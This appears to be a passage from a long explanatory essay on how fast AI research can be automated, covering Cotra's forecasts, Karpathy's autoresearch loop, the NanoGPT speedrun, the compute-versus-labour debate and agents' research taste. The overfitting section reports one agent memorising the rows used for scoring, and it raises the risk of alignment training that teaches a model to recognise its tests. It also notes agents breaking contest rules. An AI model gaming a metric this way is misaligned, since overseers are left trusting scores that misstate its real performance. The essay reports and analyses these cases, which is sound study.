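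No model has yet raised economic growth tenfold. This is what one would expect under both the medium- and long-horizon hypotheses at any of the three rates, so it doesn't favor either. It is slight evidence against the one-second hypothesis, because at the threefold rate developers have roughly reached that hypothesis's median. But a median marks only even odds, and Cotra's distributions covered several orders of magnitude. A model could also be capable enough for some time before the economy changed.

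The rates may not apply to every row, because researchers measured algorithmic progress mostly on models that learn from quick feedback. Nobody knows whether the same improvements would reduce the compute needed to learn from year-long episodes. Cotra had a similar doubt in 2020. No one could measure progress on a transformative task directly, so she assumed it would be slower than progress on benchmarks.

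This caution made the forecast less accurate. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, identifies algorithmic progress as the forecast's main error. Cotra had relied mostly on one paper, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. She lengthened the implied halving time of 16 months to two or three years. Later research found faster progress on hard problems than on easy ones like this, where researchers had already made most of the simple improvements. Even the unadjusted 16-month rate would have produced about a 23-fold reduction by 2026, compared with more than 700-fold at Epoch's rate. Cotra also assumed that algorithms for short-horizon training could improve by only about a factor of 100 before 2100. At a threefold annual rate, they would have improved that much in just over four years.

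In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version of Cotra's model in which AI speeds up its own development, with a median date of 2043. When Crox, the critic who made the comparison with later data, put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the median date moved to 2030.

Alexander also argues that the horizon assumption mattered little, because the high and low estimates roughly cancel in Cotra's average and keeping only the middle one gives almost the same date. He adds that the forecast had twelve orders of magnitude to cross, and that differences between horizons are small on that scale. The cancellation explains why the average was robust, but the horizon would still matter a great deal if one of the extremes were true, since seven orders of magnitude are more than half of twelve.

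However, faster growth has reduced the number of years they represent. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as Alexander says Cotra expected, a ten-million-fold increase takes between 12 and 13 years. At the 10.7-fold rate in Epoch's data, it takes about seven. The gap would widen again once spending on computation grew more slowly.

Alexander's case against particular horizons is weaker. He considers the "seconds" estimate ruled out because models can already do tasks that take people hours. But those hours are a time horizon in METR's sense, which is different from a feedback horizon. If a model learns mostly by predicting the next word and can then work for hours, short-horizon training has achieved more than Cotra expected. Alexander also doubts that AI needs to handle projects lasting years, since employees of AI companies may often stay for less than a year and still do valuable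 work.

### Long tasks that are cheap to check

By 2026, models could do some programming tasks that would take a person weeks or months. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks from Epoch and METR. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved one of them in 14 hours for $251. Epoch and METR believed a person would need 2 to 17 weeks. The hardest tasks remained unsolved.

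In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt explains why programming tasks like this one are easier than their length suggests. The model can write a set of automatic tests, run its program against them, fix whatever fails and repeat. It may make many bad decisions, but the tests expose enough of them for it to recover. Automatic tests also help during training, because developers can reward the model for solutions that pass.

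Greenblatt estimated that, as of March 2026, publicly available models could complete half of the easily checked software tasks that would take a person somewhere between a month and several years, provided the tasks needed no new ideas. This task length was about 20 times the equivalent for METR's tasks, and he had expected it to be only about four times. For a 90% success rate, the tasks had to be much shorter. He thought performance dropped most when a model could no longer easily check its own work, even if its developers still could during training.

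These results don't show that models have learned to do work with a long feedback loop. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggested that a series of people, each spending only a few days on the project, could probably finish such a task the same way, by making small improvements without breaking what already worked. The commenter expected a large human team working like this to produce code that was hard to maintain and full of mistakes wherever the tests didn't cover it, and saw roughly the same failures in the models' work. The tests turn months of work into many short episodes, but they are a proxy and don't measure everything that makes software good.

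Cotra, who had moved to METR, made a more general version of this argument in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. In January 2026, she had predicted that by the end of the year models would complete half of the software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In February, METR estimated this task length at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a very wide margin of error, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

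She also began to doubt that the length of very long tasks means much. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the one before, but a month-long project divides fairly easily, and a project that takes years of labour almost always has to be divided. Most large software projects might therefore be "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If so, models that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, with some copies assigning work and others doing it.

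Cotra doubted that this would work completely. People on a project benefit from an overall understanding that written instructions don't capture, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough that they don't need that understanding might take two months. A year of work on a hard mathematical conjecture may also be a single year-long task.

Greenblatt considers some AI research cheap to check, such as building well-specified internal tools, writing faster versions of experiments from precise instructions, and running some tests of prompts. But he thinks most research at AI companies needs expensive experiments or good judgement about what to try and what the results mean. Even making a full-scale training run more efficient can require costly experiments to confirm that the change hasn't damaged the model.

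He saw the difference when he gave models large projects of his own. On two software tasks that would take a person 3 to 30 years, they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research task, improving something that experts had already optimised heavily, they made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They spent most of their time on minor adjustments, had few good ideas and were poor at deciding which to pursue. These were informal trials on tasks he didn't disclose, so the numbers are rough.

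Both forecasters still expected AI research to be automated fairly soon. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would do all of it by the end of 2026, and thought this much more likely within three to five years. Greenblatt raised his probability for the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. He also reports both their medians for a weaker milestone, the point at which an AI company would do better to dismiss all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. Cotra's was early 2030 and his was early 2031.

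The remaining difficulty is a feedback problem much like the one Cotra described in 2020, except that developers must pay for each experiment as well as for the model's own work. A model could do research much faster than people if it learned to choose expensive experiments as well as the best human researchers do. But developers generally can't afford to let it practise on experiments as large as the ones it would run in real use. Greenblatt thinks it might learn enough from smaller ones.

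## Improving small language models by automated experiment

It is easy to practice improving a language model that trains in minutes, because anyone who changes its training code soon finds out whether the change helped. By 2026, AI agents (language models that can edit files and run programs) were running hundreds of these experiments with little human help. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released the best-known example, autoresearch, in March 2026.

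### One cycle of autoresearch

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, describes a project with three important files. One prepares the data and measures the results, and the agent may not touch it. A person writes the second, which contains the agent's instructions. The third is the training code, where the agent may change anything, including the network's design and the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters). Each cycle has four steps:

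1. The agent thinks of a change and edits the training code.
2. The code trains a new model for exactly five minutes on one GPU, the type of chip on which most AI models run.
3. The measuring program computes the validation loss, which is lower the better the model predicts text outside its training data.
4. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it goes back to the previous code.

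Because every run stops after five minutes, the agent can't lower the loss by training longer. A change that slows training has to make up for the lost time. One GPU can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

As Kahn (2026) points out in *The Karpathy Loop*, the agent improves the code for a different and much smaller model. The agent itself isn't trained in these cycles, but a developer could use the results as rewards to train it. A million five-minute experiments would take about 83,000 GPU-hours. At the $3 an hour listed for nanochat, Karpathy's open-source project for training small language models, that would cost roughly $250,000, plus the cost of running the agent. An AI company could easily afford this.

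Karpathy let a private version run for two days on a 12-layer model. It ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, a success rate of about 3%. He then applied the changes to a 24-layer model and measured how long eight GPUs took to train it to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the time fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The small model was therefore a useful proxy for the larger one, which takes about 170 times as many GPU-hours to train to that level as a five-minute run on one GPU. Karpathy checked the result himself with five identical runs and published the code.

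He later told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest. On Hacker News, he wrote that this second round had cut the time to 1.65 hours, partly through new network components. He cited this result in reply to critics who saw autoresearch as a version of AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for better models and settings. AutoML usually relies on random variation or evolutionary search. An agent can also read other people's code and write its own, although in this case he had told it where to look.

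An agent can also run experiments in parallel. SkyPilot, a vendor of software for running such jobs, reported that an agent with 16 GPUs took about 8 hours to reach the same best loss that a simulated agent running one experiment at a time reached in 72. The 16 GPUs gave only a ninefold speed-up, presumably because some experiments become worth trying only after others have succeeded.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

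People had been running a similar loop by hand since 2024. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) is a contest to train a language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight GPUs, without changing the stream of training or validation text. Each new record becomes the starting point for the next.

METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. This also shortened the contest's feedback loop, since fully testing a new idea requires a training run.

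METR also classified the records by originality. Ideas taken directly from existing papers or software accounted for a 6.7-fold speed-up, adaptations of existing ideas for 3-fold, and new inventions for 1.6-fold. Four records each credited an AI agent and a human. None of the four was a deep new idea, although one agent found a setting that the compiled code had silently ignored for months. METR thought these four looked much like other recent records and were too few to show whether agents have shallower ideas than people. The contest publishes only successes, so nobody knows how many failed attempts or how much human guidance they took.

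Zhao, Magka and colleagues turned the early records into a test for agents. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), an agent receives the code for one record and has to match the next. There are 19 such tasks, and the score is the fraction of the speed-up recovered:

(old record time − agent's time) / (old record time − new record time).

One human record lowered the time from 5.03 minutes to 4.66. An agent that reached 4.85 minutes would achieve 0.18 of that 0.37-minute improvement, for a score of about 49%. Checking is automatic because the benchmark runs the agent's code and the human records on the same kind of machine. Agents in early 2025 struggled to match the human records even when given a description of the change or pseudocode for it.

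A year later, agents were improving on current records. In May 2026, Prime Intellect let two agents, Codex and Claude Code, work for two weeks on a version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings (*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026). The target was the number of training steps needed to reach a given loss. The agents made about 10,000 runs, which averaged 1.4 GPU-hours each, or roughly ten minutes on an eight-GPU machine. Claude Code reached the given loss in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the 2,990 of the best human entry. Prime Intellect checked the results itself and released the logs.

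Anthropic reports much larger gains on the task of speeding up the code that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The target is again speed, which a program can measure, but Anthropic was testing its own models. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up, so the starting code must have a lot of room for improvement. By contrast, the speedrun code had already been through dozens of records when Prime Intellect's agents gained their 2%. The rise from 3 to 52 is good evidence that the models improved at this task, but it doesn't show how long a person would need to reach 52, since later gains may be much harder to find than early ones.

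### How many runs it takes to confirm a small gain

Two runs of the same training code end with slightly different losses because some details, such as the network's starting parameters, are random. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) is a post about a speedrun record set by three members of a Yale class. It reports that ten runs of the previous record's code had an average loss of 3.27941 and a standard deviation of 0.00145.

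Suppose that a change really lowers the loss by δ, and that σ is the standard deviation of a single run. If an experimenter makes *n* runs of each version and compares the averages, the difference has a standard deviation of σ√(2/*n*). To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, with only a 1% chance of accepting a useless change, the experimenter needs about

*n* = 2 × (2.33 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 20 × σ²/δ²

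runs of each version. The last column below assumes 80 seconds per run, about the length of a speedrun entry in May 2026, and leaves out the time needed to compile the code.

| True gain in loss | Runs of each version | Total training time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0045 | about 2 | 5 minutes |
| 0.00145 | about 20 | 53 minutes |
| 0.00076 | about 73 | 3.2 hours |
| 0.00038 | about 290 | 13 hours |

Halving the size of an improvement quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. An 80-second experiment can therefore have a feedback loop of many hours if the improvement is small enough.

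The 0.00076 in the table is the Yale post's reported gain over the previous record, based on ten runs of each version. On the post's published averages and spreads, that gain is only about 1.3 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce one that large about one time in ten. The post gives a p-value of 0.0014, or about one in 700, but that figure fits a test of whether the new code's average loss is below 3.28, not a test of the gain. The speedrun's rules require the test against 3.28, at a significance level of 0.01, so the record stands.

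The change, a small adjustment to how the network combines information from different words, clearly works. When both versions trained for 1,410 steps, it lowered the loss by about 0.0045, or ten standard errors. The group had used nearly all of this gain to shorten training from 1,440 steps to 1,410. They had also saved runs by testing each idea once, which was enough to discard about a third of them, and repeating only the rest eight times.

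Autoresearch's basic cycle runs each change only once. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) shows that a loop that runs each version once and accepts any improvement, however small, will accept a useless change half the time. When Zanolini and Le tried this on a small model of their own, the loop accepted a change that only renamed a variable in 8 of 20 attempts.

A loop is stricter if it compares each run with the best score so far. The first useless change has a one-in-two chance of setting a new best, the second has a one-in-three chance, and so on. Over 700 useless changes, that adds up to about six false improvements. Karpathy's agent kept 20 changes, so luck could explain a few of them but probably not most. Each lucky score also makes the best score harder to beat, so the loop may later reject a real improvement. Karpathy's tests on the larger model confirmed the combined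 effect of the 20 changes, not the effect of each one.

The final outcome, here the CORE score, can be noisier than the proxy, validation loss. Before autoresearch, Karpathy trained the previous record-setting nanochat model seven times. The CORE scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677, and three fell below the 0.2565 needed to match GPT-2. He recommends reporting the validation loss as well because it varies less. An agent that judged each change by one CORE score would take longer to run each experiment and learn less from it.

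### Overfitting to the metric

A loop that tries hundreds of changes against the same validation text will tend to keep some that help only on that text, and repeating the runs on the same text won't reveal which ones. An agent that can see the test may also exploit it directly.

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* reports a clear case of this from a 2026 experiment, in which agents had to write an algorithm to detect and segment Quran recitation data, starting from an almost empty program. All twelve runs produced a working algorithm. But one of two leading agents minimised its score by any available means, including memorising the rows used for scoring, while the other avoided such tricks even when this made its score worse. Each agent behaved this way in all its runs. The experimenters recommended scoring the final program on data that the agent has never seen, since a single score would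 favour whichever agent was more willing to game it.

Zanolini and Le describe another case, from a public contest to improve a circuit. The test inputs depended on the submitted file, which included a number with no effect on the circuit. Contestants could change this number until they drew favourable inputs. Of 400 accepted entries, 19 were such redraws. Extra runs would not have helped, because the same file always produced the same score. Zanolini and Le suggest drawing the inputs at random after each submission.

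Autoresearch's own results look better. The 24-layer model's average CORE score rose from 0.2571 to 0.2690 despite the shorter training, while its validation loss hardly changed. If the agent had merely fitted the validation text, we would expect the loss to improve more than the CORE score.

The evidence on the speedrun is older. Jordan concedes that the charge of overfitting to validation loss is hard to refute. His best reply is that the October 2024 code, scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched GPT-2 on a separate language test for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's earlier code. But contestants have set about 70 records since then, all against the same validation text.

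The problem is harder in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study in which automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures. The obvious goal for such work is to reduce how often a model misbehaves in a set of tests, but a training method could do this by teaching the model to recognise the tests. To rule this out, someone has to check the model in situations that the automated researchers could not use during their search. Even then, rare failures may take many trials to find.

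### From training code to AI research

These loops have a fixed metric, an easy way to undo mistakes, and working code to start from. AI research as a whole often lacks all three.

Someone had to choose the metric and decide what the agent could change. In the public version of autoresearch, the agent cannot change the training data. The largest single gain on nanochat's leaderboard, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, came from switching to a dataset that a human contributor had found. Karpathy had tried other datasets many times without success. An agent confined to the training code could not have found this improvement, however many experiments it ran.

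Karpathy's agent could be wrong 97% of the time and still make progress because each mistake lost only a few minutes. When experiments take longer, an agent has to predict which ideas will work before it runs them. Ji and Ding (2026), in *Rehearse*, found that this ability weakens as a loop progresses. Early on, an agent's firm verdicts on proposed changes were right 82.8% of the time. After many successful changes, the figure fell to 56.9%, not much better than chance, although the agent was just as willing to decide. Giving it a record of similar past attempts and their results raised the late figure to 83.5%. So at least part of the decline came from the agent making poor use of experience it already had, which is easier to fix than a lack of experience.

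Prime Intellect's agents also had trouble moving beyond the methods they started with. They were good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, and they borrowed heavily from human entries to the same contest. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. They sometimes tested a new optimizer without first adjusting basic settings such as the learning rate (the size of each correction), so they may have dropped good ideas too early. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check progress, but also when the agents broke the rules or got stuck on one method. The company called its set-up rough and said the results were a lower bound on what such agents could do.

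Karpathy expects every leading AI company to use loops like his. He claims a swarm of agents can work on any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate" or has a more efficient proxy, such as training a smaller network. In his plan, the agents would tune small models and promote the best ideas to increasingly large models, with people contributing "on the edges".

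## Research on frontier models

Under Karpathy's plan to promote the best ideas from small models to larger ones, each step takes longer and costs more than the last. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can take months to train. AI companies can't test every idea at full size, so their researchers rely on smaller experiments and have to decide which results to trust.

### The ladder of experiments

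The length of an experiment depends on how much computation it needs and how many chips the company can spare. The table describes a hypothetical company whose final training run takes 100 days on all its chips, and which uses nine times as much computation for experiments as for that run. It assumes that the work divides perfectly between chips and that all the computation for experiments goes to runs of one size.

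| Share of the final run's computation | Time on all the chips | Time on 1% of the chips | Runs the budget would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 days | 27 years | 9 |
| 1/100 | 1 day | 100 days | 900 |
| 1/1,000 | 2.4 hours | 10 days | 9,000 |
| 1/10,000 | 14 minutes | 1 day | 90,000 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 9 seconds | 14 minutes | 9 million |

Because teams share the chips, the third column is closer to what a researcher experiences. The smallest runs take minutes, mid-sized runs take days or weeks, and a run with a hundredth of the final run's computation takes months. The company could finish that last run in a day only by stopping everything else. It could run only nine full-sized experiments, which is far too few if a model needs thousands of attempts to learn which ones are worth running.

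The nine-to-one ratio comes from Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's spending in 2024. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development that year, but only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. Epoch AI counted a run as final only if it produced the released version, so the other 90% includes "derisking runs", which prepare for the final run, as well as tests of new ideas.

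The estimate is also uncertain because it relies on press reports, which list $3 billion of "compute to train models" separately from $1 billion of research compute, and Epoch AI isn't sure what the distinction means. OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on computing of all kinds in 2026, according to Epoch AI, so the 2024 split may be out of date. But OpenAI's split was probably not unusual. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

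### When small runs predict large ones

Small runs can stand in for large ones because a language model's loss falls with computation in a regular way. Researchers describe the pattern with a scaling law, typically

loss = *E* + *a* × *C*⁻ᵇ,

where *C* is the training computation, *E* is the loss that no amount of computation can remove, and *a* and *b* are constants. They fit the curve to a series of cheap runs and extend it to the size they care about. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured a *b* of 0.093 for transformers, the network design behind most current language models. At that value, ten times as much computation removes about 19% of the avoidable loss.

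An improvement that only lowers *a* saves the same proportion of computation at every size, so a small experiment is enough to measure it. An improvement that raises *b* becomes more valuable as models grow. Suppose an old design has a *b* of 0.080, a new one has 0.093, and they perform equally well at 10¹⁶ FLOP. A researcher who tests them at that size will see no benefit. But at 10²² FLOP the old design would need about 9 times as much computation to match the new one, and at 10²⁶ FLOP about 42 times as much.

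A second test at 10¹⁸ FLOP would reveal the difference, because the new design's avoidable loss would be about 6% lower. But that test takes 100 times as much compute as the first. A loop like autoresearch, which tries every idea at one small size, would already have discarded the new design.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that improvements of this kind account for most of the progress in language-model algorithms. Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small transformer one at a time and found that most saved less than half the computation. All the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers, together reduced computation by a factor of less than ten.

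They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design, at several sizes. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformers to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They extrapolated to a typical 2023 budget of about 10²² FLOP and got a factor of 352 for an early transformer. In the revised version of the paper, they attribute 88% of the progress they can explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose value grew with size, one of which was the switch to transformers.

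The other was the correction of a scaling law. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan used small training runs to work out how developers should divide a growing budget between a larger model and more data. Their formula put too little into data, and the Chinchilla experiments corrected it two years later. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the original models. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the two formulas give similar results at the model sizes Kaplan's team tested but diverge at larger ones. At the 2023 budget, a developer who followed the old formula would have needed 3.7 times as much computation to reach the same performance.

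Small experiments can still be useful despite these findings. Most of the individual changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested seemed to help about equally at every size, so small runs can measure their effect. This fits Karpathy's success in transferring 20 changes to a larger model. The transformer was also already ahead in the small runs, so a researcher comparing designs at that size would have chosen it but underestimated its advantage at larger sizes. An algorithm that does worse at small sizes and better at large ones would be a more serious problem, but Gundlach and colleagues raise this only as a possibility.

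Their argument also depends on small runs. The largest transformer in their scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the factor of 352 comes from extending its curve by several orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that a modest error in the LSTM's exponent, or better LSTM settings, could change the result considerably.

Small experiments can also mislead when a company combines many changes. Multiplying the separate gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured gives a factor of 21.7, but the changes together achieved only 7.9. The company therefore has to test the whole combination, preferably at more than one size, before committing months of computation to it.

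### Does computation or labour limit progress?

If AI research needs expensive experiments, adding millions of AI workers may not speed it up much. One of the readers who raised this objection to Cotra's 2022 forecast pointed to the fast benchmark progress she had cited. The records on two of those benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, came from fairly simple and mostly familiar techniques combined with massive computation, which would not have run any faster without human researchers.

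This shows that those records took a lot of computation, but better researchers might have reached them with less. More labour might replace some experiments, because researchers with more time can design each one more carefully and drop bad ideas before testing them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this replacement goes. They studied how AI companies responded as computation became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The easier it is to replace labour with computation, the more computation per employee a company should buy when the price falls. The equation they estimated is

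ln(*K*/*H*) = constant + σ × ln(*w*/*r*),

where *K* is research computation, *H* is the number of employees, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of computation. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which computation per employee rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of computation.

Whether σ is above or below 1 matters a great deal in Whitfill and Wu's model. The next table shows how total research effort changes when labour grows and computation stays fixed, assuming the two inputs start with equal weight.

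| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

If the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research effort no matter how much labour is added. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster on those chips, would then be possible only if past discoveries made new ones so much easier that progress would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

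They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two contradictory answers. When they measured computation directly, σ was 2.58, which means labour could easily replace computation. They then assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, and replaced the direct measure with the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run. Computation had become cheaper, but frontier models had grown so quickly that each experiment cost more relative to wages. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is worthless without extra experiments.

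We can't tell from the data which version is right. Companies don't publish how much computation they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training computation for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies that research used about nine times as much computation as the final training runs. A constant error in this ratio would change only the constant in the equation, but if the ratio changed over time, the estimates from both versions could be wrong.

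The second estimate is especially weak. Fixing the ratio also fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run each year, so the data contain no variation in one of the two inputs being compared. Whitfill and Wu concede that this estimate could be "badly wrong". The first estimate is sensitive to how they calculated the price of computation. When they used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1 instead of above it. Its margin of error does include 1.

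The question underlying the statistics is how well small runs predict large ones. If researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size, they can run more of them every year as computation gets cheaper. If experiments have to remain a fixed fraction of the size of frontier runs, much of the extra computation goes into making each experiment larger.

This also affects the best-known reply to the objection, which Eth and Davidson (2025) give in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They accept that a fixed stock of chips limits the number of experiments and that each new generation of models could take months to train. But they point out that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If AI researchers keep finding such algorithms, both could keep getting faster, and progress could continue to accelerate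 on the same chips.

If new algorithms are ten times as efficient, a company can train a model as good as its current one in 10 days instead of 100. But if it instead trains a better model for the full 100 days, the next experiment at frontier size will take as long as the last one. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms raise the effective computation of experiments and of training by the same proportion, so the number of frontier-sized experiments doesn't change. Eth and Davidson's reply therefore works best if developers can learn from experiments that stay small while their models improve, or if they accept smaller improvements between generations in exchange for shorter runs.

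Some models of an intelligence explosion leave out limits on experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, considers only when AI labour can replace human labour, and expressly excludes the possibility that a shortage of computation for experiments stops the explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier estimates inconclusive. They instead ask how much each improvement in AI would have to add to research for the acceleration to sustain itself. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their rough calculation, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, and tripling efficiency raises the index by about 7 points. For AI to sustain the pace without more people or chips, those 7 points would have to triple research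 effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

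They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a gain in engineers' productivity raises research output by less if experiments are the bottleneck. The survey also comes from the launch of Claude Mythos Preview, so the calculation combines a survey about one model with another model's score. But 9% is an average over more than a year. The current figure could be considerably higher if most of the benefit came with the latest models, and Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be rising.

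AI companies could provide much better evidence at little cost. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. Randomly varying how many researchers and how much computation each team gets would be more expensive, but it would directly test whether σ is above or below 1, at least for experiments of the size those teams run.

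### Research taste

A company that can run only a few large experiments depends on people who choose them well. AI researchers call this skill *taste*. It covers choosing questions, judging what evidence would answer them, and recognising when to give up on an approach. Someone with better taste needs fewer experiments to make the same progress, so taste can partly compensate for a shortage of computation.

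*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers. Human researchers had spent months on these questions and submitted the papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data encounters data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and further credits for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

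The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from one bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The main problem was how the agents tested their ideas, not a lack of ideas. Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early approaches. But the agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, got weak results and abandoned them. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a handful of possible warning signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed.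 One reviewer called this "proof by example". In both cases, the agent got an unreliable result from a small experiment and didn't run a better one, although it had more than half of its running budget left.

The agents could get feedback throughout by submitting drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds of revision, that copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They didn't change the experiments that had led to the objections, partly because the reviews listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones and the agents treated them as equally important.

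Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if an AI reviewer can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its verdicts as rewards in training, and a model could practise research without waiting for human experts. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Developers would first have to check the reviewer's verdicts on good papers.

Human peer review is a noisy standard for that check. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Even a perfect prediction of acceptance is only a proxy for whether the research turns out to be useful. Much of the evidence for the transformer's usefulness, for example, came years later, as developers trained larger models.

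Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The agents also had only six days, much less time than the original authors had, though more time might not have helped much, since the agents finished early and made no fundamental change of direction after the first ten hours. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw nearly all the same failures. They don't know how much of the work at AI companies requires open-ended research of this kind, as opposed to improving a well-defined score.

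The companies' own figures are more favourable. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions by Claude and human researchers during AI research. Claude Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 Claude models. Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation going to internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

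These figures measure different things, and none measures the speed of AI progress. Lines of code count output that may not matter, and OpenAI's figure measures how much the company uses its models, not how much it gains from them. Anthropic's 64% is the most relevant to taste, but a model could make better decisions than a person most of the time and still fail at a whole project if it doesn't detect an early wrong decision. The companies produced all of these numbers themselves. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 estimated their own productivity gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain Anthropic's engineers reported.

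Like Greenblatt, Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check. Gains from some of that work may also reach a limit. For example, if code already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, further work can at most double its speed.

Forecasters therefore often distinguish automating engineering from automating research as a whole. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt guessed that research as a whole would be automated between three months and a year and a half after engineering, with AI systems helping to close the gap. He added that the gap would probably be larger if engineering turned out to be surprisingly easy to automate.

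## Robotic laboratories in chemistry, materials and biology

AI researchers can often shorten an experiment by training a smaller model or using more chips. Chemists and biologists can do this less, because a furnace has to heat up and yeast has to grow. But part of the delay in an ordinary laboratory comes from people, who sleep and can handle only so many samples. Several groups have built laboratories in which software chooses experiments and robots perform them, and their results give some idea of how much delay remains.

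### The steps of a laboratory cycle

One cycle has five steps: designing the experiment, preparing the materials, letting them react or grow, measuring the result, and analysing it to decide what to try next.

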